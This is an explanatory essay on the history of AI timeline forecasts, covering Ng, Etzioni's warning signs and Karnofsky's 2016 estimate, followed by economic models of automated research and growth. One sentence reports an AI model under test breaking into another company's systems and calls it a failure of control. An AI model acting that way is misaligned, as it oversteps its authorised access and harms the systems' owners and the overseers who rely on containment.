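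Ng's comparison combines a claim about timing with a claim about whether safety research is useful yet. If dangerous AI is centuries away, the chance that it arrives within a few decades is negligible. But even someone who expected it in thirty years might think there was nothing useful to do yet, and Ng gave a reason to think so. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". If he was right, safety research on the programs of 2015 might have been wasted.

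This was a serious objection at the time, because there was little finished work to answer it with. Brundage, who admired *Superintelligence*, conceded that none of its better proposals for controlling an AI was ready to use, and that it had few concrete suggestions for policy. But he argued that the same research could help people design weaker AI systems well, even if superintelligence never came. The comparison with Mars was also strained, because nobody was close to living there, whereas DeepMind was already building AI systems and had taken the issue seriously enough to require an ethics board when it sold itself to Google.

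Ng later gave a different reason for waiting. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes him as saying of killer robots that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". That would be true only if preparing took little time or the warning came long in advance.

Ng's timing has held up poorly. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, the same broad family of methods he was using in 2015, so research on how to control such networks would have been aimed at the right technology. The problem also became practical within about a decade. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* recounts that in 2026 an AI model OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This was a failure of control, which is closer to what Bostrom feared than a machine "turning evil".

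### Etzioni's warning signs

Etzioni returned to the subject in 2020 with *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He proposed to watch for warning signs, which he called canaries, after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air. If one of them collapsed, he wrote, "we will have ample time" to design off-switches and to decide what AI must never do. He was denying that preparation takes longer than the warning. He named four signs:

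- AI that formulates its own learning problems, choosing what to learn and what data to collect, which people then did for it.
- Cars that drive themselves as well as people do.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues.
- Programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know.

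He also compared Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. The threat of an infinite loss can justify almost anything, however improbable the loss is. The objection is sound against anyone who says that the probability does not matter, so the argument from lead time needs a non-negligible chance. But six of the eighty researchers in Etzioni's own poll had expected superintelligence within 25 years, which makes it hard to treat the chance as vanishingly small. *Response to Oren Etzioni* (Kokotajlo, 2020) added that people routinely prepare for much less likely events, such as a house fire.

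Kokotajlo agreed that the signs were good ones, but thought they would come too late. An AI that could do everything a doctor does would already be close to human-level general AI, so little time would be left once it appeared. Signs that come early enough to be useful tend to be ambiguous. He compared Etzioni's plan to funding pandemic preparation only after a local outbreak has begun to spread.

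In an interview later that year, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni also said that as long as the signs did not appear, human-level AI remained hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out".

The sign about conversation appeared first. A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply noted that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score on puzzles like the one about the trophy from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, anyone could have a substantial conversation with a machine on almost any subject. AI can now drive cars too, and the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists driving among the milestones that AI has reached without most people treating them as alarms. AI systems do parts of a doctor's job but not all of it. They have also begun to plan and run machine-learning experiments, with uneven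 results. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, still listed experimentation among the remaining gaps in November 2026.

Whether enough time is left to prepare depends on the forecast. Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group now led by Kokotajlo, estimated in 2026 that it could emerge within 1 to 10 years, CBS News reports. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that would give about 5 to 14 years of warning. This would be enough if preparation takes a decade and superintelligence arrives near the end of that range, but far too little if preparation takes the several decades Muehlhauser expected. Planners now have to allow for a wide range of arrival dates.

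Etzioni does not think the moment has come. In early 2026 he told the news site GeekWire that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, "are still tools", and that reliable AI is "still a ways off". Yudkowsky had argued that there would be no agreed "fire alarm" for human-level AI, because people would not settle on any one sign until it was too late. To get around this, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose in *Artificial Canaries* that experts name the important milestones in advance and map how progress on one leads to progress on another, so that the signs are chosen before anyone has to interpret them.

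## 2016: The estimate of at least one chance in ten within twenty years

Bostrom and his allies had argued that even a modest chance of advanced AI was reason enough to prepare, but they relied mostly on surveys to estimate that chance. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate it himself because he wanted the organisation to make the risks of AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI could bring about a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that there was at least a 10 percent chance that someone would build such AI by 2036.

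Karnofsky began by asking, as a funder, how many people a development would affect and how deeply. The most ambitious changes to American policy that Open Philanthropy had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought a funder should also ask whether anything in a field could compare with the largest changes in history. For most fields the answer is no. He thought AI was an exception because farming and industry both seem to have grown out of new technologies and ideas, which are products of human intelligence.

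### Three ways to be transformative

A phrase like "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. An AI system counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, without human help, and that technology becomes widely credited as the main cause of a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
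- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The jobs condition refers to what AI can do, so a system could meet it years before employers adopted it. The other two conditions depend on a transition that people can recognise only after it has happened. If someone had applied the same test to steam engines in 1800, the answer would have been unclear for decades. It may not be possible to settle the 2036 forecast that year unless AI has met the jobs condition by then.

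Karnofsky included the words "without human help" to distinguish transformative AI clearly from the systems of 2016. He did not expect scientists to disappear, and thought people and machines together might work faster than machines alone. Under this definition, a system that makes scientists much more productive but still depends on them does not meet the condition about research.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does not require a human-like mind, because he wanted to avoid debates about whether machines could be conscious or have emotions, which had little bearing on how much AI would change the world. It also does not require AI to match people at everything. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enormously while being poor at most other work. Almost any human-level general AI would be transformative,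 and the main exception would be one that cost more to run than the people it replaced. But transformative AI could also arrive earlier through narrower systems. This breadth makes the estimate easier to defend, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one.

### What the estimate says

Karnofsky was "fairly (not highly) confident" that the most thorough investigation possible would give a chance of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would give at least 1 percent. He also wrote that no data or argument justified confidence about dates, and that trying to estimate the chance might be futile.

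If the chance of transformative AI is the same each year, a 10 percent chance over twenty years works out to about 0.53 percent a year, or one in 190. With an annual chance of *p*, the chance of getting through twenty years without transformative AI is (1 − *p*)^20, and setting that equal to 0.9 gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/20).

| Chance within 20 years | Constant chance per year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
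| 1 percent | 0.05 percent | about 1,380 years |
| 10 percent | 0.53 percent | about 132 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 20 years |

If the chance is exactly 10 percent over twenty years and the rate stays constant, there is a 59 percent chance that transformative AI is more than a century away. Karnofsky's figure is therefore compatible with thinking that it will probably not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now working on it. He described transformative AI as "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

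In the companion post, Karnofsky also wrote that if the chance within twenty years had been negligible, he would still have funded work on AI risk but would not have given it such high priority. He considered twenty years urgent because philanthropy often works slowly, by supporting fields and institutions while they grow. The short window also weakened an objection he had once given a lot of weight, that future AI would be too different from today's for early safety research to be useful. If advanced AI arrives within twenty years, its methods are more likely to resemble current ones. He had also come to think that some of the technical problems were worth working on whatever the date.

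### Evidence he thought weak

Karnofsky first looked at surveys and computing trends, and decided that neither was strong evidence. The best survey available was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most cited AI authors. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, which Karnofsky relied on, reports that the poll's mean date for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2034, ten years after the median. The mean date for a 90 percent chance was 2168, almost a century after the median. Both the mean and median dates for a 10 percent chance fell within Karnofsky's twenty years, but he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts.

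He also thought the surveys could be biased in either direction. People who choose to answer them may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make the dates too early. They may also have projected past progress forward without allowing for the money and researchers then entering the field, which would make the dates too late. One prominent researcher, whom Muehlhauser identifies as Stuart Russell, estimated that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the 1950s.

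Computing trends looked more objective, but they could only help predict when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. Muehlhauser listed estimates that ranged from "already" to 2087, partly because nobody knew how much computation a brain does. Processing power alone is also not enough to reproduce what a brain does. Computers had probably matched the processing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own food outside the laboratory and helped other robots build a home. The trends roughly agreed with the experts' forecasts, but Muehlhauser suspected this was because the experts had heard of the trends. He was 70 percent confident that high-level machine intelligence was between 10 and 120 years away.

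### Many special methods or a few general ones

Karnofsky put more weight on whether different intellectual tasks need different algorithms. Reading papers, choosing a research problem, designing an experiment and writing up the results look like very different activities. If each needs its own algorithm, AI has to acquire them one at a time, and transformative AI is probably far off. If the brain instead reuses a small set of algorithms, a few discoveries could bring rapid progress in almost everything at once. He thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view.

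Most past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, but much of the recent progress came from deep learning, a general way of training large neural networks on data. In a standard test of image recognition, which allows five guesses at the correct label for each picture, programs' error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015. A trained person's error rate was 5.1 percent. Deep learning also halved errors in a standard test of speech transcription between 2011 and 2015, and it helped the program AlphaGo defeat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five.

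The most suggestive example was a system that learned to play many different Atari video games about as well as people, without special tuning for each game. Karnofsky pointed out in a footnote that the researchers trained a separate copy on each game. The result therefore showed that one method could learn many skills, but not that one system could have them all. He also noted that the image programs failed badly on pictures unlike those they had trained on.

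He concluded from this that deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality, might be enough for transformative AI. He asked people who worked on deep learning how plausible that was.

### The advisers and their list

Karnofsky's main technical advisers were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Karnofsky acknowledged that they were close friends, early in their careers and not representative of the field. He trusted them because they were at the forefront of their subject and willing to discuss it with him at length.

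They had spent several months listing "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Three other young researchers joined them. It was not clear that the list was very long or that any problem on it needed decades of trial and error. Many of the problems might share a solution or be solved by further work on deep learning. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where researchers could name several difficult steps that were bound to take time. But he said unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow everything down. Taken together, the advisers' own estimates put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more.

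Outsiders could not check this central part of his case. Karnofsky had not published the list, and he told readers that they would have to build their own trusted relationships with experts to reach the same view. He also conceded that his advisers might have missed some obstacles, so their inability to name them is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the people he consulted could have told him that the obstacles were many and large, and they did not.

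### The record of false alarms

AI researchers had been too optimistic before, and some critics thought this was reason enough to ignore them now. At Karnofsky's request, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the best-known forecasts to their original sources and found that the optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973.

Some of the forecasts were as bad as their reputation. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good estimated in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" was about twenty years away, and by 1970 he had moved his guess for an ultraintelligent machine from 1978 to about 1994, give or take ten years.

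Other famous examples turned out to be distorted. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". When Simon made his much-quoted 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, he also expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face.

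The optimists were also not the whole field. In 1972, a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27 percent | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32 percent | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42 percent | none |

At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, no system matched an adult in all areas. About six in ten respondents had therefore been too optimistic, though the largest single group had not. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Hubert Dreyfus criticized the field's methods in detail in 1965, and Muehlhauser found his criticisms largely correct. Muehlhauser guessed that a funder who had spent less than 15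 hours on the subject in those years, mostly talking to Simon and Minsky, might well have been persuaded by them. After more than 40 hours, he thought, the funder would probably have agreed with Shannon.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned how hard the problem was, and the optimism did not return in the same form. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. In 1984 researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn one another against raising expectations too high.

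Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the early forecasts, and he thought enthusiasts' claims deserved some discount. But he saw only one period of overconfidence, followed by four decades of caution, and thought this was too little evidence that AI forecasts always predict progress too soon. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that we can learn less from past forecasts of any kind than one might hope, because people often state them too vaguely for anyone to judge whether they came true.

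The history raises a doubt about Karnofsky's method, because a funder in 1960 who relied on three brilliant young researchers working on the newest approach would have heard from people like Minsky. By 2016, though, the evidence had changed. Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from programs that worked on carefully simplified problems, whereas deep learning had matched people on large collections of real photographs and recordings.

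### The burden of proof

Another objection is that predicting a new industrial revolution is an extreme claim, which needs extremely good evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed, but pointed out that two such transitions had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. He added that each had sped up innovation, arguably making another transition more likely.

The probability his reply implies depends heavily on how one counts. Two transitions in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, or a 0.4 percent chance in any twenty-year period. One transition in 300 years gives about 6 percent. Both figures are below his estimate, so history alone does not justify 10 percent, but it shows that the starting point need not be close to zero.

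The long-run forecasts gave Karnofsky a better argument. The most cited AI authors put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 90 percent well before two centuries had passed, and he had met very few people who thought transformative AI highly unlikely within the next few centuries. If the chance is 90 percent over 200 years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance over the first twenty years is 21 percent. A critic who accepts the long-run forecast but wants a figure far below 10 percent has to show why the chance should be so much lower in the early years. There are good possible reasons, such as a long series of discoveries that must happen in order.

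Karnofsky later discussed an estimate on his blog, Cold Takes, that was based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. *Forecasting Transformative AI* gives the estimate's central result as 8 percent by 2036, close to the 10 percent he had reached by talking to experts.

### Small chances and enormous stakes

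Karnofsky had himself warned against a kind of argument known as Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises you an unimaginably large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to justify handing over the wallet. Karnofsky had criticised the case for working on AI risk as an argument of this kind.

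Karnofsky thought the new case was different. The mugger's victim knows only that he cannot prove the probability is very low, and that does not make it reasonably high. Karnofsky had investigated for about a year, and the results could have come out the other way. He also thought 10 percent was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller chances. As a check, he considered meat from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat, and a cancer drug that worked against many kinds of cancer as well as Gleevec works against a few. He gave each a chance of 5 percent or less over the same twenty years, excluding in his footnotes cases in which AI itself brought them about.

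The estimate covers only the chance that transformative AI arrives, and a grant does good only if other conditions also hold. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in time, a 10 percent chance that things would then go catastrophically wrong without preparation, and a one in a thousand chance that a programme of grants would prevent the catastrophe. The grants then have one chance in 100,000 of making the difference. These figures are invented, but Karnofsky did say in his companion post that a catastrophic accident did not seem very likely overall. He thought the stakes more than made up for the low probability.

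An argument that ends in a small probability is a Pascal's mugging only if the numbers leading to it lack good reasons. Most work to prevent rare disasters has little chance of being what prevents one, and it can still be worth paying for. Karnofsky gave detailed reasons for his estimate of when advanced AI might arrive, but he was much more tentative about the later steps.

### Other candidates for a transformation

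If AI deserved attention because it might transform the world, other developments might deserve it too. Karnofsky's candidates included biology advanced enough to redesign the human body or brain, very cheap and clean energy, and new kinds of manufacturing, such as building objects atom by atom. He also listed social science good enough to change how people live, pandemics, extreme climate change, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or culture.

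Karnofsky didn't think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next twenty years. Pandemics were the main exception, and Open Philanthropy already worked on them. He thought AI stood out because recent progress had been fast, there was a plausible route from there to a transformation, and no one could name a clear obstacle. AI might also speed up most of the other items on the list, whereas cheap energy, for example, would not obviously lead to better AI. He hadn't investigated many of the alternatives to his own satisfaction, so this comparison is the least developed part of his case.

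### Halfway to 2036

By May 2026, halfway through the twenty years, nobody had built transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it. This is weak evidence about whether he was right. At a constant rate, a 10 percent chance over twenty years implies a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing in the first ten, and a 1 percent chance implies a 99.5 percent chance. Someone who had held exactly 10 percent and learned nothing else since would now put the chance by 2036 at 5 percent.

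Karnofsky said in advance what would have lowered his estimate, chiefly a longer and more varied list of open problems. Events since have instead favoured the view that a few general methods can solve many different problems. The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, now underlies systems that write prose, software and mathematical proofs. Unsupervised learning, the obstacle he had singled out, was overcome early, since language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text.

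He would also have lowered it if his advisers had given longer odds. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, and they have become far more confident that powerful AI is near. They are also less neutral than they were, because their company sells AI. The other two tests were surveys that put the 10 percent date much later, and computing trends that put brain-like processing power several decades away. The most cited authors gave a median 10 percent date of 2024. That year has passed without the machine they described, as a 10 percent forecast implies will happen nine times out of ten, and computers have become more powerful.

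Recent forecasts have more often been too cautious than too bold. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive writes that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, and it had not. New models were reaching benchmarks faster than most experts had forecast, though he warned that projecting recent trends forward also drives financial bubbles. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI would be able to complete during the year. By early March, the forecast was clearly too low.

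The estimate now draws more criticism for being too low. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, compared it to the announcement of a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship. Just as a few passengers begin to heed someone shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, the expert announces a 10 percent chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as the next week. Yudkowsky thought such concessions made people less alarmed than they should have been. The comparison assumes that the danger was already obvious in 2016, but it was not obvious to most AI researchers. A researcher who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded replied that almost everyone then thought human-level AI was a long way off, and that acting on a real chance of it within two decades "looks like a great call in hindsight". Another contributor called Karnofsky's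 passages on deep learning and the open problems "pretty prescient".

Both sides of that argument are about timing, and the past decade has provided much less evidence about scale. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews explains how he came to regret a 2015 article in which, as a journalist, he treated worry about AI as a distraction from global poverty. He had assumed that if the danger were real, financial institutions, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already be responding. He now works for Coefficient Giving and takes such predictions seriously, but remains extremely sceptical that AI will make the economy grow by 30 percent a year.

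## 2017 to 2020: Economists model automated invention

How much automated invention would speed up growth depends partly on how quickly inventions get harder to make. The dispute over Jones's 1995 paper had relied on totals for the whole economy, which could not show whether the researchers working on any one product were achieving less than before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studied individual products and found that researchers were achieving less over time. The final version, published in 2020, reached the same conclusion.

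They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and decades later it takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved. A headcount would leave out laboratory equipment and treat all researchers as equally able. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided total research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. If companies have to recruit less able people as they expand, those people earn less, so they add less to the total.

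### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Narrower and broader counts of the industry's spending give figures between 8 and 26.

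Other fields showed the same pattern at different speeds. The crop figures in the table count research on both seeds and crop protection. The heart disease figures measure research effort by published clinical trials and results by years of life saved.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3 percent | 13 |
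| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8 percent | 10 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2 percent | 11 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | −3.3 percent | 21 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3 percent | rising |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5 percent | 20 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2 percent | 10 |

Cotton is an exception only on this broad measure. When only seed research is counted, cotton's research productivity fell by 3.4 percent a year. A field's research productivity can also rise for a while before it falls. In cancer research, it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. Each published clinical trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

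Chips, crops and medicine might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also used company accounts to follow 469 listed American companies across three decades. Measured by sales growth, research productivity fell by an average of 11 percent a year, and it rose at only 12 percent of the companies. This evidence is rougher, because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research.

One measure of research results across the whole economy is the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. It fell by a little less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. If research productivity halves every 13 years, the United States has to double its research effort that often just to keep growth constant.

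Falling research productivity may not fully explain slow growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that established companies might be spending more on research that only defends their market position. A later study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, described in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* by the American think tank EIG, followed American companies' research spending, patents and growth for more than four decades. It found that companies were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that ideas still helped them grow. Growth had slowed for some other reason that affected all companies, whether or not they innovated. EIG suggests two causes: slower growth in the supply of workers, and the slower spread of new methods from leading companies to the rest. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI systems doing research would produce ideas more easily than Bloom's figures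 imply, but faster growth would not automatically follow.

### Two very different exponents

The measurements also give a value for φ, the exponent in the idea production function that describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If doubling research effort doubles the rate of new discoveries, so that λ is 1, research productivity falls by 1 − φ percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, so 1 − φ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8. For the whole economy, 1 − φ is about 3.4, so φ is about −2.4.

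Chips come out better even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Each percentage point of progress made the next one only slightly harder, but there were a great many of them because demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for a huge expansion in research.

These two values lead to opposite forecasts for AI that does research. If AI research effort rises in proportion to technology, growth accelerates when λ + φ is above 1. The sum is 1.8 with the figure for chips and −1.4 with the figure for the whole economy. AI systems that mostly improved chips and software might therefore speed up their own progress, while progress would slow if the same number of systems worked on everything else. Kremer's estimate of φ from the population record was 0.4, between these two values of φ.

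### Moving tasks from people to machines

Charles Jones, who had written the 1995 paper, also worked on a theory of what would happen if machines took over the researchers' jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began with the spinning jenny. It models the economy as a large number of tasks. People do some of them and capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, does the rest, so automating a task moves it from labour to capital. This matters for growth because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people.

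In an earlier version of this model, by the economist Joseph Zeira, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending however cheap it becomes. If machines do a share *m* of the tasks and technology improves at a rate *g*, output per person grows at *g*/(1 − *m*) in the long run, because better technology raises output and part of the increase is invested in more machines, which raise output again. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks and 3 percent when they do two thirds.

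Automation should therefore have raised growth over the past two centuries. But for most of the twentieth century, American growth and capital owners' share of income were both fairly stable, even as machines took over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues replaced the assumption of fixed spending shares with an idea from the economist William Baumol.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 Baumol observed that sectors whose productivity grows quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Farming, for example, has become far more productive, and its share of output in rich countries has fallen towards zero. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, because the slow sectors become relatively expensive even though they don't become less productive.

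Suppose that 100 workers make shirts and cut hair, that a shirt and a haircut each take one day of work, and that people always want equal numbers of the two. The workers produce 50 pairs a day. If new machines let a worker make ten shirts a day, a pair takes 1.1 days of work, and output rises to 91 pairs. About 91 percent of the workers now cut hair, and haircuts take the same share of spending. If shirts take no work to make, everyone cuts hair and output reaches 100 pairs. After that, the economy grows only as fast as haircutting improves.

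Real buyers are more flexible. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is zero in the example of shirts and haircuts, and one in Zeira's model. When it is below one, tasks that become cheap take a falling share of spending, and every task is essential. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" economy, because the tasks in shortest supply limit everything else.

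The arithmetic is simple when the elasticity is one half. Suppose that all tasks matter equally and each begins with an output of 1. Machines then raise output to *x* in a share *m* of the tasks, while the others produce *z*. Total output is

1 / (*m*/*x* + (1 − *m*)/*z*)

As *x* grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes and total output approaches *z*/(1 − *m*). If *z* stays at 1, making half of all tasks free at most doubles output. If the workers who used to do the free tasks move into the remaining ones, *z* rises to 1/(1 − *m*) and the limit is higher.

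| Share of tasks that become free | Highest output if the other tasks stay the same | Highest output if all the freed workers move into them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100 percent | no limit | no limit |

The middle column fits tasks that extra workers cannot speed up, such as waiting for a clinical trial to show whether a drug works. The right-hand column optimistically assumes that every displaced worker can do any remaining job equally well. A real economy would probably fall somewhere between the two.

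Both limits depend on the elasticity. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the value in a later model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. At that value, making half of all tasks free raises output by at most 19 percent if the other tasks stay the same.

In the middle column, automating the first 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by ten, and automating the next 9 percent multiplies it by ten again, for a hundredfold rise in total. Automating the last 1 percent removes any fixed limit on output. The same arithmetic applies to research, because an invention takes many steps and a slow experiment can hold up any number of good hypotheses. An AI that could do nine tenths of a scientist's work might therefore seem close to transforming research while most of the potential gain was still out of reach.

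### When growth stays steady and when it rises

Growth can stay steady even as machines come to do almost everything, if they take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year and nothing else improves. Workers move into fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more of their time. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year produces long-run growth of about 2 percent. Starting from no automation, machines would do 63 percent of tasks after a century and 95 percent after three. In a simulation of this kind, workers still eventually earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are so valuable.

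Machines usually also get better at tasks they already do, as tractors did after they replaced horses. When this happens, growth generally speeds up, capital's share of income rises, or both. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth accelerated as long as automation continued.

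The acceleration becomes much stronger once machines can do every task involved in producing goods. Output is then simply technology multiplied by the stock of machines, and the machines can produce more machines. Output grows at

*g* + *sA* − *d*

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *s* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is the output of each unit of capital and *d* is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year, people invest 20 percent of output and machines lose 5 percent of their value every year. If *A* is 0.5, the economy grows by 7 percent a year. When *A* has doubled, 35 years later, it grows by 17 percent, and after another doubling by 37 percent. The growth rate has no ceiling, but output is finite at every date.

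### When machines do the research

Automating some research tasks once and then stopping would raise technological growth only temporarily. If φ and the elasticity of substitution between tasks are both below 1, technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate returns to what it was because the remaining human tasks soon limit research again.

If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, the effect is the same as hiring more researchers every year. A fixed number of scientists can then sustain steady growth, which they could not do in Jones's 1995 model. By Bloom's figures, research effort in the United States has to grow by 5.3 percent a year to keep growth constant. At an elasticity of one half, machines could supply all of that increase by taking over a little more than 2.5 percent of the remaining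 research tasks each year. AI could therefore automate research quickly and still only keep growth from falling.

Growth can become infinite in finite time if machines do all the research, because they replace people in Kremer's loop between population and invention. If people are still needed to produce goods, the loop explodes when λ + φ exceeds 1. With λ equal to 1, this means φ must be above zero. The loop explodes with the φ of 0.8 for chips but slows down with the −2.4 for the whole economy.

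An explosion is also possible without full automation, but only if no task is a weak link. When the elasticity is exactly one, the condition is

*r* > (1 − *m*)(1 − φ)

where *r* is the share of research tasks that machines do and *m* is their share of the tasks in producing goods. If machines do half of each and φ is 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25, so growth explodes. With φ at −2.4 the right side is 1.7, so it does not. Even if machines did all the research, they would also have to do more than 71 percent of the work of producing goods. The published proof of the general condition contained an error, and in a corrected copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Jones credits the economist Philip Trammell with a valid proof.

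Below one, a single essential task that only people can do is enough to prevent the explosion. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found the same in a model fitted to American data.

### Limits that full automation would not remove

Even an economy that needed no workers could run into other limits. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. One is that scientists have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI might escape this problem, since it could absorb far more existing knowledge than any person can. The other is that earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. AI might not solve this problem, since a cleverer fisherman, in their comparison, does not change "what is in the pond".

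Physical laws could also make some tasks weak links, whether people or machines do them. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many calculations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943. Power plants have improved far less, and thermodynamics limits how much of their heat they can turn into work, a limit that faster computers do little to raise.

Good's intelligence explosion might not cause economic output to explode. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself until it is almost infinitely productive at intellectual work. If production also needs physical work, and productivity at that work improves slowly, total output might rise only modestly. Output would explode if the AI could keep inventing much better ways to do the physical work, but nobody knows whether the laws of nature allow that.

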